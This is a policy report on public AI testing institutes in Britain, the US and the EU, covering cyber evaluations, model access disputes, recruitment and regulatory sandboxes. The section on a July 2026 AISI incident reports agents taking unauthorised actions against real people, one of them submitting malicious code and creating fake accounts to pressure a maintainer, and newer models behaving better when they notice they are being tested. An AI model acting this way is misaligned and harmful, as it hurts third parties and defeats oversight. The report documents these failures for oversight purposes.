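AISI's ranges have generally lacked human defenders and defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, a security team might notice strange activity in the first hour and disconnect the affected machines. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones, but Thesis9 reports that Zero Energy still had no security team monitoring it. AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because undefended ranges are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

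A simulated infrastructure network also leaves out much of the physical plant. Taking control of a simulated controller does not show that an attacker could damage the pump it operates. The pump may have a mechanical limit that no software can override, or an engineer may hear something wrong and shut it down by hand. But real plants also contain old devices that accept any command, and these may be easier targets than the devices in a purpose-built test network.

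The consultancy Booz Allen has gone further by testing AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, a model went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These results deserve some caution because Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the scenarios itself, but they make it harder to argue that unfamiliar industrial equipment will delay AI agents for long.

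### How the results reached infrastructure operators

AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April and used it to advise organisations to install updates regularly, restrict access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. This advice is sensible for an office but harder to follow for an operator that can update its controllers only when the plant is shut down.

Lack of access to Mythos hindered the hurried American response to the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still waiting for access weeks after the release, when a British institute had already tested the model and published its results.

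One reason was that the developers were choosing who got their strongest models. Anthropic ran a programme for selected partners called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. These programmes often included large business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). It made commercial sense to start with companies whose software millions of people use, because a fix there protects all those users. A small water utility that runs its own old equipment benefits much less and is unlikely to be chosen.

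In July 2026 the White House began deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC, though a White House official said that it did not approve releases. The same week, it launched a clearinghouse with the private sector to deal with software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already proposed a centre that would collect reports of AI-enabled attacks from banks, utilities and other operators and warn the rest. IFP expects CAISI to contribute little to that centre unless CAISI's budget grows well beyond the current request.

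Britain first concentrated on its own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, has led work on using frontier models to defend public bodies. The official case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* links this work to the jump in hacking ability that AISI had measured in Mythos and GPT-5.5. Two pilots helped to fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the Cabinet Office then announced in October that it would extend the programme.

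The pilots covered government systems, which officials can repair themselves, whereas a private operator may depend on a manufacturer for each fix. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that finding vulnerabilities with AI protects key services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. Government departments remain targets too. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

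After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's findings can therefore reach operators through an agency they already know. Neither AISI nor the NCSC can order operators to make changes, so whether an operator acts depends on its budget and its regulator.

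### What CAISI does

CAISI tests models and has wider duties than AISI in setting standards and comparing American technology with its rivals'. IFP notes that the AI Action Plan only recommends the centre's tasks, using "should" rather than "shall", so the plan does not legally require anyone to carry them out.

The centre depends on agreements with developers to test closed models. Its predecessor signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and they provided for access to major new models before and after release. Open models require no such agreement, so CAISI could download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 and test them for as long as it liked. Oddly, this means the American government needs a company's consent to study the most capable American models but not China's leading open ones.

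Developers' consent may not be entirely free. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the administration asked it to, according to CNBC, and a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill has good reasons to agree. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American oversight therefore relies partly on pressure from the White House, which can work quickly but can also change without a vote in Congress.

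### Who can compel a developer?

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model or internal documents, or to delay a release. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt deployment. Narayan had promised a month earlier that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not commit to giving AISI powers of its own.

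The European Union's AI Office can compel companies to act. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The company must give them access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

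A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That is enough to discourage refusal, although the powers have existed for only four months.

The Act does not create a licensing system, however, so a developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model. The Office's power to evaluate models is mainly for checking compliance or investigating a suspected risk. AISI often sees a model earlier, when it is still relatively easy to change, and has had more opportunities to find problems before the public is exposed to them. But it has fewer ways than the Office to act if a company ignores a problem.

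### The access dispute of 2026

AISI's early access to new models came into doubt on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. President Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations two days earlier. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

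Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House then changed its position. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

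Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without some models for longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. Even 17 days could matter, because a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower a month after its predecessor had failed.

### Does dependence on goodwill weaken the testers?

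An institute that needs a company's permission has a reason not to offend it. The institute might soften a criticism or accept too little time for testing, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The Commons committee is more concerned that companies may stop cooperating. In its view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or incident disclosure, and it offers no remedy when a company disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe.

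One argument for voluntary testing is that it has led developers to fix real flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Cooperation has also given AISI privileged access to information about how companies develop their models, which they might share less willingly if the law required it.

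These repairs show that the testing is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is independent, because a company is usually glad to hear about a flaw it can fix in a day. A finding that would delay a profitable model by several months is a harder case, and there AISI can only try to persuade the company. AISI's public statements offer some reassurance, since an institute mainly worried about pleasing developers would probably have been quieter. It has reported that OpenAI's newest models can take over a fairly well-defended network, and it told the Prime Minister that the industry's safety methods may not be good enough.

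The September dispute was different because the pressure came from a government. A British access law might not have solved it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. The EU's powers are similarly limited because they apply to models on the European market. When an American company does not sell a model abroad, Britain and the EU depend on the goodwill of the company and the US government for access.

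A legal right of access would be more useful for models that are about to go on sale in Britain. It would guarantee AISI a minimum amount of testing even if relations with a developer broke down, and voluntary agreements could still cover earlier versions. Companies might start to offer only the legal minimum, but that risk seems worth taking for models that British banks or power companies will rely on. The law would have to specify what testers are entitled to, including access to a version without safeguards.

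### When a test causes an incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which spanned several models. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and disclosed it publicly on 4 August.

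In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

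A short trial is a poor safety check. Ten incidents occurred in 122 runs, a rate of about 8%. If every run carried that risk, a trial of five runs would have had about a 65% chance of showing nothing unusual. The actual risk probably differed between models, which makes a small trial even less reliable if it uses only one of them. Testers should therefore plan for behaviour they have not yet seen and, before the first run, limit what an agent can reach.

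Cutting off the internet altogether would be the simplest precaution, but some tasks require an agent to look things up or download software. An agent that cannot do so may appear less capable than it is. Testers could instead provide copies of the websites it needs, allow connections only to an approved list, or have a person approve anything the agent sends out. They could also monitor the agent's actions as they happen. AISI discovered the problem through data leaving its network, after the agents had already acted.

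American agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance in October. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), it urges developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models and to stop models from escaping. The guidance is voluntary and addresses developers, but public testers face the same risks. They arguably need stricter rules, because they deliberately remove safeguards that a company's customers would normally have.

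It would also help if someone outside AISI investigated such incidents. The institute was open about this one, but it decided what to investigate and when to tell the public. The British government is considering how to collect reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, and it could include the institute in that scheme. In tests on industrial equipment, an hour's delay in containing an agent could be far too long, so those tests should use replicas with no connection to a working plant.

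## How do public AI bodies recruit technical staff?

Public AI bodies recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the companies whose models they test, and the companies pay far more. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Even a $2 million package is about ten times AISI's top technical salary.

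Companies also hire faster. Leading AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A civil service competition usually takes months, and a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime.

### Hiring without an open competition

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* sets out ten categories, including temporary appointments, highly specialist skills and secondments, in which a person works for one body while still employed by another.

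Departments can approve most temporary appointments themselves, and the Commission audits them afterwards. Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists the cases that need the Commission's approval first. They include appointments longer than two years and those with a salary at or above the bottom of the senior civil service's pay band 2, then £97,000. The department has to explain why existing staff could not do the job and why an open competition would not work. The Commission can refuse, or approve a shorter appointment than requested.

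The salary rule was awkward for AISI because it pays some engineers as much as other departments pay their directors. In 2024 it asked the Commission for help, and they tried out "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments, on agreed conditions, before it knows whom it will hire. AISI's conditions covered the type of role and how it chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first and monitored AISI's reports on them. It then raised the department's limit, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

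Even before the scheme grew, AISI relied heavily on hiring by exception. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request counted 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August, all but one below the senior civil service. DSIT called the number typical and said many of its recent appointments by exception were of technical staff for the institute.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists the better-paid appointments reported from April to September 2025, plus a few from October. Of its 33 entries, 15 are AISI posts, all temporary appointments for 24 months. They include AISI's heads of testing and alignment, its chief information security officer, and software engineers and researchers. AISI may have made more such appointments, because the list omits people whose names are confidential.

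The other 18 entries are all secondments, including 12 lawyers lent to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months. Most public bodies on the list were borrowing staff temporarily, whereas AISI was building its core team.

Those contracts will soon expire. AISI reported eight of the 15 appointments between April and July 2025, so most of those eight probably end around mid-2027. Any extension at this pay level needs the Commission's approval. Another of the ten categories lets departments make suitable appointees permanent, but AISI would still have to persuade them to stay.

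Officials can also use exceptions to hire friends. After several appointments drew public interest, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied, but recommended clearer justifications and better records. When it asked again in December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out its recommendations in full and the rest in part.

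### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its staff a base salary and a technical allowance. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. The table gives the pay levels in AISI's September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*, with the pension contribution calculated for each.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
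|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

At level 7, the salary is £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base alone, or £21,613, which brings the package to £166,613. If the contribution applied to the whole salary, it would be about £42,000, so the split saves the government roughly £20,400 a year per person at this level. The split also means that promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds nothing to the pension.

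The AI Security Institute raised base pay during 2026 without raising total salaries. The level 7 base was £71,525 in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June. By September, the base was £3,080 higher and the allowance was £3,080 lower. The change is worth about £890 a year in extra pension but does not affect take-home pay.

Few recruits will start at the top of the pay scale. The June post was on a team that studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. AISI expected to fill it at level 4, or perhaps level 5 for an exceptional candidate, so a realistic offer was £85,000 to £95,000.

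That pay is still generous for publicly funded research. In August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a researcher on a 12-month contract. The job was to build AI agents that protect old industrial controllers in sectors such as energy and water. It pays little more than half as much as AISI's level 4, though it may be more junior, since the Turing asked for a master's degree or equivalent experience.

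AISI partly makes up for its gap with the companies by offering access to several developers' models before release, plenty of computing power, and research without pressure to ship a product. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He helps lead AISI's red team, which tries to make models misbehave. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had expected to set technical safety research aside but found far more scope for it outside the companies than he had assumed.

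These attractions work best on people who already care about AI risk and can afford the lower salary. AISI may find it harder to hire an experienced security engineer who has no particular interest in AI policy and has a family to support in London.

### Tests, vetting and nationality

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests the people it hires by exception. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test at home, and have two to four interviews. The interviews usually cover the candidate's research and past behaviour at work, and the last is with senior leaders. In the June advert, AISI also asked for the ability to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work.

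Applicants for policy and operations posts have a similar number of interviews and sometimes give a presentation. They do not have to use the rigid answer formats common in civil service interviews. This probably helps outsiders, who might otherwise lose marks for not knowing them.

AISI's adverts give no timetable, and all these stages would be hard to fit into a week. Class approval saves time mainly by removing the need to apply to the Commission separately for each well-paid recruit.

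Every successful candidate needs a criminal record check and baseline security clearance, which covers identity, employment history and the right to work. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level up, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed vetting, which is for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten years.

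AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

An engineer who moves from California to join AISI on a 24-month contract may meet the residence requirement for a counter-terrorist check only as the contract ends. Until then, AISI can give that person plenty of unclassified work, such as breaking a chatbot's safeguards, but probably not tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. For those tests, it needs people who have lived in Britain for years, a much smaller group.

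### The United States and the European Union

Most US federal staff are on the General Schedule, whose 2025 cap of $195,200 in Washington nearly equals AISI's top salary. By early 2026 NIST was offering $121,785 to $197,200 for jobs evaluating AI systems, according to the listings site FreshGovJobs. IFP recommends paying senior researchers and team leaders more than the cap. CAISI could do this through special posts for senior scientists and other specialists, or through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the normal competitive hiring process.

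CAISI has used direct-hire authority to speed up recruitment. This authority lets an agency appoint qualified applicants without the usual ranking, but it does not raise their pay. NIST invoked it to recruit engineers and scientists who study the security of AI agents, citing a "severe shortage of candidates".

Some terms would put off people with secure jobs elsewhere. One NIST post advertised on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, could last up to four years without a new competition. But the recruit might first have to serve a one-year trial, after which the agency would decide whether keeping them "advances the public interest".

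The government can also borrow staff from universities, non-profit bodies and other levels of government for a limited time under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The home institution usually keeps paying them, and the agency can reimburse it, so a researcher can keep a university salary and a job to go back to. Georgetown University paid Ben Buchanan this way while he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Act does not cover companies, so OpenAI could not lend CAISI an engineer under it.

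Other federal agencies can lend staff to CAISI through a "detail", often while continuing to pay them. This could suit tests that need specialists in nuclear or biological weapons, whom CAISI would rarely need year-round. IFP regards both kinds of loan as stopgaps, too small to staff even the cheaper version of CAISI that it costed.

Fellowships and similar programmes bring in people earlier in their careers. NIST's Professional Research Experience Program (PREP) places researchers in its laboratories through universities. *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, a vacancy notice from the university consortium SURA, offered $80,000 to $150,000 and required only a bachelor's degree. Such programmes can train future evaluators, but they won't quickly supply people who can lead a difficult test.

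The European Union's AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, fixed-term staff who do not have to pass the entrance competitions for permanent EU officials. Contract agents in the European Commission's own departments can normally serve for six years at most and generally have to be EU citizens. The Office can therefore keep a specialist much longer than AISI's 24 months, but it cannot easily hire the Americans and Britons who make up much of the field.

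### How energy and financial regulators hire

A regulator's freedom to hire AI specialists depends largely on its legal status. Ofgem is legally a government department, so its staff are civil servants and it must follow the civil service rules on open competition. The Bank of England, which supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees financial firms and markets, are outside the civil service. They set their own pay, do not need exceptions from the Civil Service Commission, and can recover the cost of supervision from the firms they supervise.

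The United States has a similar divide. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise banks, have their own pay scales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission mostly uses the general federal one. Financial regulators in both countries are therefore better placed than energy regulators to compete for AI specialists, although flexible pay does not prove that they have hired many.

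Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, is staffed by civil servants but can fill senior technical posts through temporary appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) records that in January the Commission approved a director of data for Ofwat for 24 months. The director was in the same pay category as research engineers at AISI.

Ofwat used the ordinary process for a single appointment. A class approval is more useful to a body hiring many similar people, and an energy regulator may need only a handful of AI specialists. Several regulators could perhaps apply for a class approval together, with the same conditions and interview panel, so that they would not each have to learn how to test a machine-learning engineer.

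Secondments are another option. The Competition and Markets Authority already borrows lawyers from private firms, and DSIT runs a programme that brings private-sector specialists in AI and data into government. One of its 2025 postings lasted six months, which is long enough to examine a company's proposal or train colleagues but too short to follow an AI system from its approval through its first winter on the grid. A regulator therefore needs at least a few permanent staff who understand the technology.

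### Staff numbers and departures

AISI has grown quickly. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By May 2026, The Star put AISI's whole workforce at roughly 100, while the institute itself counted more than 100 technical staff alone. Either count is at least seven times the Taskforce's number of researchers, so the special hiring arrangements seem to have worked.

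In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings on its vacancy board. At least four, including one for a research director, invited expressions of interest rather than applications for a particular opening. The list may have been short because AISI had filled most of its posts, or because its budget for 2026–27 had fallen and the extra money announced that month had not yet reversed the fall.

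The leadership has been less stable. Irving, the chief scientist, left in 2026 for family reasons, to return to California and start a non-profit research organisation. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time role at the end of September because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remains vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In May, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. In November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the AI Security Institute's letter to the Prime Minister as directors.

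Neither Irving nor Leung announced a move to an AI company. Their cases are weak evidence about the engineers, however, and AISI does not appear to publish its turnover rate or where its staff go. AISI could easily count how many staff leave for companies whose models it tests, and the figure would help Parliament judge whether the salaries are high enough.

CAISI has had more trouble filling the director's job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. The department switched to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

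In November the centre still had no permanent director. ABC News reported that the centre had also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research. Not publishing may make hiring even harder, because researchers build their careers on published work and AISI promises them the chance to publish.

### Conflicts of interest

Public bodies that test AI need staff who have worked at AI companies. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their leading models, according to The Star, so they depend partly on colleagues who have seen that training as company employees. These colleagues know where safeguards tend to fail and can tell when a company's answer is incomplete. But they may also own stock in their former employer, share its view of the risks, or hope to return to it.

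Shares are the easiest problem to deal with. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a £10,000 stake would have grown to more than £2 million over that period. Nobody holding a stake that large could credibly oversee tests of Anthropic's models, but few engineers could afford to give it up.

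A shared outlook is harder to police. In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz complained that AI specialists on loan to the Biden administration might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner later applied this argument to Buchanan. His research centre at Georgetown received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. In the White House, Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

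Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show where the money came from, but not that anyone told him what to do. Donors often support people who already agree with them. Cruz's complaint is more convincing as a point about which staff governments borrow. If one foundation pays for much of the research in a field, an administration that recruits from that field will often hear the foundation's views, even if every recruit is honest. Recruiting from several kinds of employer would help more than adding disclosure requirements.

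Both countries have safeguards for individuals. In Britain, people appointed by exception are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to be honest and impartial. Their department carries out background checks and must deal with any conflict of interest. AISI's September advert described criminal-record, fraud and security checks at length but did not mention shareholdings, which are at least as important for this job.

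American rules emphasize finances more. The NIST post on USAJOBS required a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. NIST asked the manager of CAISI's partnerships with AI companies for the same form. Ethics officials can check these forms, which are not open to the public. Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests.

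Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs that officials take when they leave. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has independently scrutinised how departments apply them, a role set out in its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. When David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, left to become a consultant in December 2025, DSIT limited his involvement in commercial matters during his remaining time in post.

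Former ministers go through a similar process. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that reviewed the move noted in the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector.

For most of AISI's staff, the next job is probably a bigger source of conflicts of interest than the last one. Testers on 24-month contracts have to start looking for work well before their contracts end, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models they are testing. AISI could require staff to report any job talks with a developer and immediately take them off that developer's evaluations. It could also offer more of its temporary staff permanent posts, so that fewer would have to look for other jobs.

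## How can specialists outside government work with regulators?

Specialists who do not want a government post or secondment can still influence how regulators treat AI. They can answer consultations, help write standards, join a regulatory sandbox, do publicly funded research, audit AI systems or report the flaws they find. Much of this work is unpaid, and regulators are usually free to ignore the advice.

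### Consultations and parliamentary inquiries

A regulator that wants to change its rules or guidance normally publishes a proposal with questions, and anyone may answer. It has to consider the answers but does not have to follow them.

Ofgem's plan for an AI sandbox is a typical case. The consultation ran from 26 January to 20 March 2026, and Ofgem announced its decision on 3 June. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) reports 32 responses. Some respondents wanted technology companies and start-ups to be able to lead projects. Ofgem refused because it wanted each project to have a leader from the energy sector it could hold to account, but it promised clearer guidance on how technology companies could join as partners. It kept the rest of the design "broadly as proposed".

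Respondents are therefore more likely to change the details of a scheme than its basic design. A specialist with little time may do better to respond earlier. Ofgem, for example, held an earlier call for input on the sandbox while it was still asking whether anyone needed one.

Companies employ staff to answer consultations, while academics usually do it in their spare time. Of the 23 respondents Ofgem named, only one was a university, Strathclyde, and none was a consumer group. Consumer groups do sometimes respond, and Citizens Advice is among the respondents in Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, on its general AI guidance. Regulators could get a better balance by paying for substantial contributions, or by interviewing experts instead of waiting for them to write.

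Between 17 June and 12 August 2026, Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) invited energy companies, AI developers, consumer groups and other regulators to say what evidence would show that an AI system in the energy sector works safely and fairly. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, responded. So did the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), which advised Ofgem against setting universal error rates or creating a new assurance regime before the evidence justified one. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good practice guidance, a fairly light measure. This fits the consultancy's advice, but Ofgem was already considering such guidance when it asked for responses.

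Parliamentary committees also collect written evidence from anyone and question some of the contributors in public. A committee can embarrass a regulator, though it cannot give it orders. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. Its report, at the start of 2026, recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA did so on 19 October, about 20 months after the inquiry began, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

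The guidance gives examples of good and poor practice in consumer protection, governance and operational resilience. In July the FCA had also published a review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) said followed criticism from MPs. The committee probably succeeded partly because it asked for guidance, since the FCA had long said that it would not write special rules for AI.

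### Standards committees

Standards need more of a specialist's time than consultations do, but they can have more effect, because engineers and auditors use them directly.

In the United States, NIST mostly develops standards in the open. In January 2026 CAISI gave the public about two months to comment on how to secure AI agents. Anyone could send evidence, such as a record of an agent exceeding its permissions. The next month NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, though a power company could write them into its contracts.

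Funding limits what NIST can do with such contributions. IFP estimates that with $26 million a year, CAISI could meet with outsiders twice a year and send a small team to international standards bodies, but could not add AI-specific incident response to industry standards. Infrastructure operators would probably find that addition more useful than another general framework.

Specialists outside government can help write the European standards that support the EU's AI Act. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing them, and experts join through their national standards body, which in Britain is BSI. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed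 that deadline.

Participants or their employers generally pay to attend years of meetings, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Outsiders also cannot easily read the drafts. The EU funds some representation of consumers, workers and small businesses, but those representatives may not include specialists such as power engineers. Grants for individual experts would help, as would publishing the reasons for rejecting a technical objection.

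### Regulatory sandboxes

Sandboxes let a regulator watch a product in use before deciding how to treat it. Independent specialists can rarely enter a sandbox alone, and usually join as partners of a bank, an energy company or the regulator.

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Firms that are still experimenting can use a separate Supercharged Sandbox, according to the FCA (2025). The FCA reports that it first consulted on live testing and received 67 responses, including from academics, civil society and AI testing experts. It then hired Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, as its technical partner.

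The first group consisted of NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. They tested for roughly six months. The second group began in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. It consists of Barclays, Experian, UBS, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group, which is taking part through Scottish Widows. Their uses of AI include payments made by agents, detecting money laundering, and explaining customers' credit scores (FCA, 2026). The trials involve real customers under controlled conditions, according to Retail Banker International (2026).

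The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the main public result is its October guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), which drew partly on live testing. This helps other firms, but it also gives participants an advantage because their habits can become the regulator's examples of good practice. Scottish Widows has been in both groups of participants. The evaluation would be more useful if it described the tests that failed or that firms abandoned.

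The energy regulator Ofgem runs an AI Reg Lab, which it describes as a table-top exercise. A licensed energy company, alone or with a technology partner, presents a real or hypothetical use of AI to an independent panel of AI and regulatory experts. They discuss the risks and how Ofgem's rules would apply. Ofgem held the first lab in October 2025 and scheduled another for February 2026.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) lists six lessons from a July 2026 lab on using AI to help decide on investments in critical infrastructure. Participants concluded, for example, that people must remain accountable for investment decisions, and that a company should not base a major investment on a recommendation it cannot explain or challenge. These lessons are sensible but general. They do not specify how many years of past data an engineer should test a model on before trusting its advice about a new substation.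 Ofgem removed identifying details to protect the participants and stated that the findings do not represent its policy.

Ofgem's technical sandbox, a 12-month pilot, should produce more detailed evidence. Companies will run AI systems away from live operations, using anonymised, synthetic or sometimes real operational data. Only licensees, market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project, but universities and technology companies can join one. Ofgem planned to open applications in late autumn 2026, start testing in early 2027 and publish the lessons by the end of that year.

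To limit favouritism, Ofgem (2026) proposed free participation, a legal agreement to prevent unfair commercial advantage, and publication of what the sector can learn. Participants could still weaken publication by labelling every awkward result confidential. Synthetic data lets testers create rare events, such as a storm that cuts several power lines at once, but only those that somebody thought to include.

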